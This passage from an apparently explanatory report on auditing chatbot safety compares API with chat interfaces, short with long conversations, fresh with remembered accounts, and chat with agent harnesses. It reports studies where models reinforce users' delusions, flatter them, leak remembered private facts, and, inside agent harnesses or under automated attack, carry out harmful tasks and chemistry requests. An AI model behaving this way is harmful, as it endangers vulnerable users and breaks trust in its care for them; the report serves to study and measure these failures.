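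In other comparisons, the direction of the difference between the API and the chat interface also varied by model. Scarso and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro rated the ethnonationalist claim at 15 through the API and about 36 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast rated it at 75 through the API and averaged 5.5 on the web. However, 13 of its 15 web replies were bare zeros, which the researchers interpret as a breakdown rather than a judgement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested longer conversations, also found that the direction differed between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

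In the 63 pairs that Wang and colleagues tested, the chat interface scored from 28 points below the API to 3 points above it, so a rate measured on one does not set an upper or lower limit for the other.

The subset argument also fails for lists and totals, because an API call isn't an interaction path through the chat product. An auditor who obtains dangerous instructions through the API has a real finding about the API, but she can add it to a list of the chatbot's harmful replies only after she reproduces it in the chatbot.

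### Objections to the comparisons

Companies rarely disclose which *checkpoint* (saved version of a model) their chat interface uses. Wang and colleagues matched the names as closely as they could, but some of the gap may come from comparing two different models. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute the gap to the system prompt or a filter. It matters less to an auditor who wants to know what users receive, because testing the wrong checkpoint through the API would also mislead her.

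Benchmarks also differ from ordinary conversations. Prompts in one of these benchmarks contain 25 worked science questions followed by a multiple-choice question, and few people send a chatbot anything like that. Instructions meant to make a chatbot friendly might lower its score on such a test without making it worse for users.

Pu and colleagues used real patients' questions and found that API and chat replies differed greatly in style but less in medical content. GPT-5.3 invited the patient to continue the conversation in 98% of its ChatGPT replies and 71% of its API replies. The medical concepts in its replies overlapped almost as much between ChatGPT and the API as between repeated runs on the same interface.

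Companies have since released successors to the models in these studies, so the exact gaps are unlikely to apply to current products. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default on 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the difference in invitations to continue reversed with the next version, GPT-5.4, which made them in 67% of ChatGPT replies and 99% of API replies.

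The differences seem to persist in newer models, however. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and found lower hostility scores through the API than through the chat interface.

### Choosing a surface

The API is the right interface for some audits. Many companies build their own products on it, and an auditor who wants to know what those companies receive should test it directly. The API also lets her change one setting at a time and repeat a test thousands of times.

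To support claims about how ChatGPT or Claude affects ordinary users, an auditor needs to test the chat interface, and these tests are slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering bot detection, and they warn that terms of service may restrict automated queries. An auditor with a small budget could search for problems through the API and then check the important ones in the interface. This would confirm problems that occur in both, but it would miss any that occur only in the interface. To look for those, she would also need to test the interface with some prompts that had revealed no problems through the API.

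She would need to repeat the interface tests too, because a company can change either the API or the chat interface alone. Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4's ratings of the ethnonationalist claim on the web ranged from 10 to 92 in late October and early November 2025. About a week later they ranged from 70 to 75, with no documented version change. The average rating through the API was 24.8 both times, so an auditor who monitored only the API would have missed the change.

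## The first reply compared with long conversations

A chatbot's twentieth reply can differ from its first even when the model, interface and account stay the same. An auditor who sends one message to each new chat sees only first replies. Researchers who compared early and late replies found that some models became more dangerous as conversations went on, while others became more careful. A harm rate measured on first replies can therefore understate the harm in longer conversations for some chatbots and overstate it for others.

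### Why later replies can differ

Before each reply, a language model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a user writes that the clocks in his flat are sending him signals, and the model calls the pattern intriguing. That reply is part of the input when he writes again, and the model tends to respond in a similar way. Over many turns it also picks up his vocabulary, tone and assumptions. This helps if he is writing a novel but can do harm if he is losing touch with reality.

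The original ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words of conversation, so earlier material dropped out after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens (short pieces of text), which lets a shared false belief persist much longer.

A long conversation can also make a model safer, because it contains more evidence that someone is unwell. A different model may also take over partway through a chat, since OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

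Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail, even if its behaviour never changes. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a 20-turn conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. An auditor who finds harm in 1% of single replies and 18% of 20-turn conversations has therefore not shown that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. To show that, she would need to compare the rate of harmful replies at turn 1 with the rate at turn 20.

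### OpenAI's warning and later changes

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not publish figures on how often this happened.

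OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also claimed the new version was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described more training of this kind, intended to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that only become clear over several messages. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A model that was already 95% reliable could not improve by 50% on the same test,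 so the 2026 tests were presumably harder.

OpenAI has since added tests. Its October system card update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on mental health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. It also covers MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents as a way to test everyday conversations about mental health as well as emergencies.

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation based on over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access. Through the API, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%.

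### Twenty turns with ChatGPT

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by a team mostly from Princeton University, tracked ChatGPT's behaviour turn by turn in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers used 14 opening messages, of which five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four raised more open-ended subjects such as AI consciousness. They sent each one to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

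Two assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject to something safer, and referring the user to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The figures below are the total strength per turn, averaged over the two graders.

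| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same overall score for referring the user to help. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. An auditor who stopped after five turns would have rated GPT-4o too favourably and GPT-5 too harshly.

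She would also have missed most of the difference in harmful behaviour. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. Over the whole conversation, GPT-4o scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 for reinforcing delusions and about six times as high for escalation.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. For delusions and escalation, this gap was largest at the start and disappeared after about turn 15, so a test of first replies would have exaggerated it. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the chat interface, but the difference in its negative behaviour (0.31) is less than half its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

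The sample is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. GPT-4o's score of 0.81 for referrals has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. Some conversations also departed from the average pattern. In one, GPT-4o recommended professional help early and then began to escalate around turn 7. In another, it first suggested rest and a crisis line around turn 15.

The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours. The correlation was 0.09 for harmful advice and 0.68 for referrals to help, the highest of the eight behaviours. The finding about timing is therefore based on the behaviour they judged most consistently.

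The simulated user is a bigger concern. It was instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking and never to end the conversation, whereas a real person might have stopped. In one conversation it kept sending messages while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if this were true. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o and replaced GPT-5 as the default, so these scores don't describe ChatGPT today.

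### The same model name two months apart

The Princeton team compared its API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark it had adapted. The comparison used the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the name of the API endpoint, *gpt-5-chat-latest*, had not changed.

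GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months. If a change in the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's scores would probably have shifted too.

OpenAI's update of 3 October is a likely cause, although *LLM Spirals of Delusion* doesn't identify one. According to OpenAI's documentation, this endpoint serves whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, and the tests took place at about the time of the update.

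If this explanation is right, OpenAI disclosed the change in its release notes and published before-and-after evaluations on 27 October. But someone who had the August results and saw the same model name in October would have misjudged the model's behaviour. An auditor therefore needs to record the date of every conversation as well as the model's name.

### The same history given to different models

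A model's replies influence what the user says next, so by turn 20 of a free-running conversation, two models may be responding to quite different messages. Nicholls and colleagues avoided this by giving five models the same history. It came from a 116-turn conversation in September 2025, in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who gradually convinced himself, with encouragement from ChatGPT, that he was living in a computer simulation.

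The team then used the API to send each model 12 worrying messages, such as one about a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Each message came with no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

| | Average risk | Average safety | Change with more history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
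| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell slightly and safety rose |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history, 1.50 with half and 2.12 with all of it. With no history it denied being conscious, but by the end of the conversation it described itself as an emergent mind. A one-message audit would have found GPT-4o fairly cautious. The same audit would have underrated Claude and GPT-5.2, which challenged the delusion more strongly when given the conversation in which it had developed.

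This experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because Lee's beliefs became more extreme as the conversation went on. The team also collected only one reply to nearly every message. An OpenAI model wrote the assistant's side of the history, so the results describe how Claude continues a conversation that has already gone wrong. Such conversations may be rare if Claude has been replying from the start.

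In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They took real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and replayed short stretches to newer models, which replied to each of the user's messages in turn. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation added in front. With 350 additional messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some conversations were too short to extend that far, so part of the rise may reflect the change in which conversations were included, although the paper also plots versions with a uniform sample.

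In an analysis that controlled for what the chatbot had already said, each additional 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and replies that claimed or encouraged a close relationship by about 6. Attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4 points. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that actively facilitated harm.

Moore and colleagues picked stretches of conversation that contained harmful replies, so their rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter. When they sent the histories to GPT-4o again, it gave delusional replies 50% of the time, compared with 86% in the original logs. Selecting for harmful replies explains at least some of this drop. They suggest that missing features of the original product, such as its system prompt and memory, may also have contributed.

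*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar split between models in simulated conversations with distressed users. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was also delusional, while three smaller open models intervened less. The smaller models could recognise the distress when asked about it directly but did not act on it in the conversation.

### Single-turn and multi-turn scores

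In December 2025, Anthropic reported how often its Claude models responded appropriately to single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and how often the same models did so in multi-turn scenarios on that subject.

| | Single messages | Multi-turn scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

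The three models score almost the same on single messages but differ by up to 30 points in the multi-turn scenarios. An auditor who chose between them using only the first column would have known little about how they behave in longer conversations.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from conversation length itself. The multi-turn test has its own scenarios and also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Longer conversations also give the model more chances to fail. If Opus 4.5 had a 1.4% chance of failing at each turn, and one failure meant failing the whole conversation, it would pass 87% of ten-turn conversations, about what Anthropic found. The same calculation gives Opus 4.1 a pass rate of 75%, well above its actual 56%. Anthropic doesn't state the number of turns, so ten is only an illustration.

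Anthropic also tested whether its models could recover after an older Claude model had mishandled a real conversation about suicide or self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. In a similar test on sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, yet it was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations that started afresh. A model that seldom starts flattering a user may still continue flattery that is already in the conversation, and a test that always begins with an empty chat can't detect this.

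In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports the two kinds of test separately. In multi-turn tests, the model behaved similarly to its predecessor, though it gave too much detail in some conversations about reducing harm.

Short tests can also mislead an auditor about what makes a model fail. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how often models yielded to users on medical questions. In single-turn tests, they yielded 2.0% of the time when the user cited no evidence and 3.1% when the user cited several fake sources. In multi-turn tests, both rates were higher and the order reversed, with models yielding 8.7% of the time to no evidence and 5.7% to several fake sources. An auditor with only the single-turn results might reasonably focus on fake citations, when persistence without evidence was the greater problem.

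Similarly, all three chatbots in *TherapyProbe* (2026) passed tests in which a user directly disclosed a crisis, but each sometimes failed when a simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The researchers searched for conversations that would go wrong, so these results don't show how common such failures are.

### When longer conversations look safer

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), a study of replies to people in crisis, argues that single-turn tests provide a "clinically meaningful lower bound on model performance", because the first response may be the only chance to prevent immediate harm. That is a good reason to test the first response, but it doesn't make the result a lower bound. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o performed best on the first message, so its score there was closer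 to an upper bound. The claim fits Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 better.

Other studies have found that models improved over a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) instructed models to play characters, which at first made them comply with more harmful requests. As the dialogues went on, the models refused more of these requests and behaved more like models without a character. In dialogues that kept the focus on the character, they also refused harmless requests more often.

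*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after a user had disclosed it several times. Even so, 14% of the responses encouraged the user to keep talking to the chatbot.

The effect of conversation length on factual accuracy depends on the model and on what the earlier turns contain. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered fewer questions correctly and said "I don't know" less often as conversations with misleading content grew longer. Other models reacted differently, and DeepSeek seemed to need suitable context to answer reliably. A test with isolated questions would have overestimated Qwen2.5's reliability and underestimated DeepSeek's.

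### How many turns to test

Twenty turns is a common length for these tests. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used this length after pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns, most of which converged by about turn 15. Transluce's simulated conversations averaged about 20 messages, or roughly ten turns. By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues note that delusions linked to chatbots often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges.

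Convergence by turn 15 is weak evidence that nothing happens later, because a simulated user can run out of things to say. The Princeton team anticipated this and instructed Kimi K2 to restart the conversation whenever it stalled or became repetitive, but a real person who returns every evening brings new events from his own life.

Replaying real logs solves that problem, but the user's messages were replies to a different chatbot. If the new model urges him to see a doctor, his next message, already written, won't respond to that advice. Long logs are also hard to share. Moore and colleagues kept their main test to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove personal details from longer histories, and they did not release the extended ones. Outside auditors can therefore test the first few turns of a chatbot with fairly few resources, but users and companies hold most of the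 conversations that most resemble the reported cases of harm.

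## Fresh accounts compared with accounts that have a history

Many chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next, so someone who has used one for months and a new user may get different replies to the same message. Auditors mostly test new accounts, which have no remembered facts to disclose and are therefore a poor guide to some privacy risks. The evidence on other risks is more mixed, and protections for minors should make some users' accounts safer than the auditor's.

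### What an account adds to the prompt

A language model doesn't remember its users. The company's software stores information about them and supplies it again later. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest arrangement, which many products use:

1. The software extracts a fact from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian", and saves it as a line of text.
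2. When the user opens a new chat, the software adds the saved lines to the system prompt.
3. The model reads them before the user's message and can use them in its reply.

ChatGPT draws on references to earlier conversations as well as saved facts, according to *PromptPET* (2026). It may save details without being asked, according to a January 2026 ChatGPT help page reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). *FORGETMENOT* cites research in which users had initiated only 4% of ChatGPT's memory entries.

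An account with an empty memory still has a subscription tier, which can determine which model replies and how many messages the user can send. The company may also ask for the user's age or estimate it from their behaviour, then apply stricter rules to people it believes are minors.

### Starting clean, and staying clean

Auditors have a good reason to turn memory off, because with memory on, an earlier question could change the answer to a later one. If one auditor asks a chatbot about debt and then about holidays, a colleague who asks in the opposite order might get different results.

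Wang and colleagues also started every trial in a new browser profile when they compared APIs with chat interfaces. Such controls remove all the information a product has gathered about a returning customer. The researchers did not compare companies with one another, partly because they had Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT but Pro accounts for Claude and Gemini.

An auditor can't count on getting a clean account back by deleting its history. *FORGETMENOT* tested five chatbots on free accounts in June and July 2026, using two invented people with 83 personal details each. The researchers worked these details into ordinary conversations without asking the chatbots to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and asked about each detail directly ("Do you remember my…?"). Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

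| | Details found in memory by any direct check | Details visible on the memory page | Questions answered correctly, memory kept | Questions answered correctly, everything deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The fifth chatbot, the companion app Replika, still answered 13.4% of the questions correctly after deletion.

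The first column counts a detail if it turned up even once, while the last two are rates. ChatGPT had stored at least four-fifths of the details but gave the right one in only about a third of its answers. A user who asked a single question could easily conclude that it had not stored the detail.

ChatGPT stored 91% of the details about health. The help page from January says that OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user explicitly asks, so either the training had limited effect or OpenAI defines sensitive details more narrowly than the researchers do.

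The deletion results are harder to interpret. Copilot answered almost as many questions after deletion as before. But in a second set of accounts, where the invented users had pasted in text containing words like "remember", deletion cut Copilot's correct answers from 33.3% to 1.9%. Deletion may have failed or been delayed in some accounts but not others. A chatbot can also guess a detail with few possible values, though the team chose unusual values to make this less likely. An auditor who needs a clean account should probably create a new one.

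### Remembered facts in the wrong message

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep remembered facts out of messages where they don't belong. It uses *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its social setting. For example, a patient's doctor may need to know what medication she takes, but her landlord doesn't.

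The researchers built the test from invented people:

1. Software generated ten adults aged 21 to 70, with names and addresses.
2. For each person, a language model wrote up to seven facts in each of nine areas of life, such as health and housing, for each of three events, such as a promotion. That allows up to 189 facts, and the average profile had 147.
3. The researchers paired each profile with about 46 tasks, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a loan.
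4. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering as three types of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the facts on which all the labels agreed.

A typical task had about seven necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones. The researchers gave each model the person's memories and one task, and asked it to write the message. They did this five times per task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which facts each message stated in full.

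Let A be the set of facts that are inappropriate for at least one task. The violation score is

V = (1/|A|) × Σₐ maxₜ,ᵢ R(a, t, i),

where R is 1 if run i of task t reveals fact a and 0 if it doesn't, and t covers only the tasks for which a is inappropriate. A single wrong message is enough for a fact to count as violated, however many other messages leave it out. In one example, a message telling a university's financial aid office about a change in finances also mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medication.

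Across eight models, violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 44.4%. GPT-4o's low rate is less impressive because it also included only 44% of the necessary facts, the lowest share of the eight.

An account with no memories would score zero, which is no use to anyone whose chatbot knows about a divorce.

### Why violations grow with use

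With one run per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five runs per task, they reached 25.1%. Every task started from the same memories and GPT-5 never saw the earlier tasks, so the rise can't mean that it became more careless as the user gave it more work.

The score rises because it is cumulative. If every fact had a constant, independent chance of leaking in each task of about 0.25%, 9.6% of the facts would have leaked after 40 tasks. The same calculation predicts 39.6% with five runs per task, well above the 25.1% the researchers observed. A likely reason is that some facts leak much more readily than others, so extra runs often repeat old leaks instead of adding new ones.

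The growth still matters to the user, because she can't take back a fact once her employer has read it. But an auditor should report this growth as accumulated exposure and give the rate per message separately.

Another experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues is better evidence about account history. They kept the number of necessary facts in memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts it included stayed about the same. So a longer history increased this risk, at least when the added facts were irrelevant to the task.

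The researchers used no real accounts in these tests. They put the memories into the prompt, using a template extracted from ChatGPT in September 2025. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes such tests for assuming a flat list of memories and leaving the model to work out which ones are relevant. A product that filters or groups memories first might leak less.

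Later work with CIMemories has focused on open models rather than the successors to GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) adapted CIMemories to conversations between two AI agents and tested seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Reasoning versions of the Qwen models leaked more than the ordinary versions, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that reasoning reduced violations in a larger Qwen model. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained small open models to withhold inappropriate facts without omitting necessary ones, and reported that the improvement carried over to tests with accumulated private information.

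### Memories that change the answer

PersistBench covers newer models than CIMemories and instead tests whether memory worsens the reply to the user herself. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 combinations of a question and a set of saved memories. In some, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. In others, they recorded a belief that shouldn't affect an objective answer. In a third group, a memory was helpful, and the researchers checked whether the model used it.

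| Failure rate | Unrelated memory affects the reply | Reply defers to a stored belief | Helpful memory not fully used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

The first two columns are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail. They also counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that as few as 20% of its individual replies failed.

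The controls are more useful for comparing accounts. When the researchers swapped in memories from other test items, failures caused by unrelated memories fell by a factor of two to twelve. Turning memory off also substantially reduced deference to stored beliefs. An auditor with an empty account would therefore have underestimated both problems on these questions.

She would also have missed the benefits of memory. In a separate test, the researchers passed a memory to the model only if it was similar enough to the question. The strictest filter cut the average failure rate from 50% to zero for unrelated memories and from 88% to 14% for stored beliefs, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. If a user with a nut allergy asks about dinner, an account that remembers the allergy could be safer than a fresh one.

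Sometimes the amount of memory matters more than its content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often models left decision-critical information out of their answers. A long memory that did not contain the preference being tested raised Gemini's rate of omission from 16% to 40%. Adding one line saying that the user had dyslexia, a low income, little schooling or English as a second language raised the rate by at most eight percentage points in any model.

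### Eight hundred people's own accounts

All of these tests use invented users. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) instead recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same questions, without any user history, to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

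On all nine recommendation questions, which covered topics such as films, restaurants and university courses, the answers varied more among real users than among API calls. When asked for companies that the user might like, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the participants between them received all four possible answers.

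The gap in recommendations is very large, but account history may explain only part of it. The study compared logged-in chats with API calls, so its results also reflect every other difference between the two. Wang and colleagues later found differences between APIs and chat interfaces even with new accounts and memory turned off. Comparing real accounts with new ones in the same chat interface would isolate the effect of history much better.

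The procedure may also have increased personalisation. The survey told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions. Half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it, some because they were reluctant to log in. The researchers checked 32 usable links to the original chats and found that four contained earlier conversation, despite the survey's instructions.

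The study gives good reason to doubt that one account's results represent everyone's. It doesn't show whether an audit of new accounts would be too harsh or too lenient, because it didn't measure harm, and more varied recommendations aren't necessarily more harmful.

### Accounts that belong to minors

Age is the clearest example of account information that should lower the risk. If a chatbot is more careful with a 14-year-old who asks about extreme dieting, an auditor with an adult account will overestimate the harm to teenagers who registered with their real age. The result may be about right for teenagers who claimed to be adults, unless the company works out how old they are. A new account gives an age-estimation system little evidence, so testing with one is a weak test of whether the system would recognise a child after three months of homework questions.

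An account's history could also weaken the protection. Wang, Ho and Koyejo warn that an educational model might look safe for children in a test without memory but become less safe as it accumulates a history with a child. They didn't test this. The CIMemories profiles all describe adults, and neither FORGETMENOT nor PersistBench compared accounts registered at different ages.

An auditor would need at least four accounts to separate the effect of registered age from the effect of account history: a new and a used account registered to an adult, and the same for a teenager. If she compared only a new adult account with a used teenage account, the stricter rules for teenagers could offset the effect of a harmful history, and she would see no difference.

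### Making a history repeatable

Deliberately building a realistic history is slow and somewhat unpredictable. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tried to give ChatGPT accounts political views through conversation. ChatGPT saved one user's support for abortion rights after eight prompts, but nothing about gun rights after eleven supportive prompts from a Republican user. The researchers eventually had to tell it directly to remember some of the Republican user's other views. Two accounts built this way differ in how they acquired their memories as well as in their politics.

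*FORGETMENOT* needed about 400 hours of automated conversation over two months for just two invented people. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped their long-term memory features during the study, so the team had to exclude both.

Simulating a user's history takes less effort than using real accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried three kinds of simulated history through the API: random old conversations from other people, old conversations relevant to the question, and a short written profile. The profile produced the most varied recommendations, generally more varied than those in real accounts. An auditor who used it without first checking it against real users could therefore exaggerate the effect of personalisation.

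*PromptPET* notes that some products now let users import memories from another service. An auditor could use this to load one person's saved facts into a group of new accounts, another person's facts into a second group, and nothing into a third. She could then repeat the test without rebuilding months of conversation. The imported facts wouldn't recreate the old chats. Each question might also add a new memory, so she would need to randomise the order of the questions or use a new account for each one.

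## Answering in chat compared with acting as an agent

A chatbot that can only reply may give bad advice, but an agent can also send emails, move money or delete files. Researchers who compared the two mostly found that the same model refuses fewer harmful requests when it has tools. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model and the software around it, and some agents look safe only because they fail at their tasks.

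### What an agent adds to a reply

Developers turn a chat model into an agent by putting it inside a *harness*, software that connects the model to tools. As with Actions in custom GPTs, the model reads a description of each tool and writes a *tool call*, structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which might be a web page, a file or an error. An agent can plan a series of these calls and use each result to choose the next, then finish with a message to the user.

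A chat-only test contains no tool calls, so an auditor who collects 10,000 chat replies learns nothing about how often the model would delete the wrong file. She can't apply the 3/n rule to the zero deletions she observed to get an upper limit on that rate.

An auditor can still use chat to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and might hope that a model that won't explain how to commit fraud also won't commit it when acting as an agent.

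### Early comparisons

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight tools, all simulated, with no effect outside the test. The researchers scored harm with a rubric of mostly mechanical checks, such as whether the agent had emailed the right address. A separate AI judge recorded refusals.

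They also rewrote 76 of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in one reply. When no one tried to get round the models' safeguards, all four models tested refused more often in chat. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 44, not 76, so the comparison may have covered only 44 tasks. If so, the gap was ten tasks for GPT-4o and three for each of the Claude models.

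*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested the effect of letting models retrieve outside information. Refusal rates fell on all four benchmarks, two about bias and two about harmful requests. Adding safety instructions recovered only part of the loss in most cases.

### Identical chemistry requests

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent the same 50 requests to models on their own and inside five harnesses built for scientific research. The requests were for ways to make a chemical more harmful. The researchers sent each one three times, and three AI judges, all running GPT-5.5, assessed the replies. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

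| | Model alone | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The choice of harness made a large difference for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-6-Luna, the newest model. But under an automated attack, GPT-6-Luna gave harmful replies to 2% of requests on its own and to between 8% and 30% inside the harnesses. Harnesses can also make a model safer. Under the same attack, CACTUS reduced GPT-5.2's rate of harmful replies from 56% to 36%.

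The 72% for DrugAgent is the share of requests for which at least one of three replies was harmful. Half of the individual replies were harmful. The researchers did not have chemists check whether the harmful answers were correct, and DrugAgent cut GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of the answers may not have worked.

### How tools affect refusals

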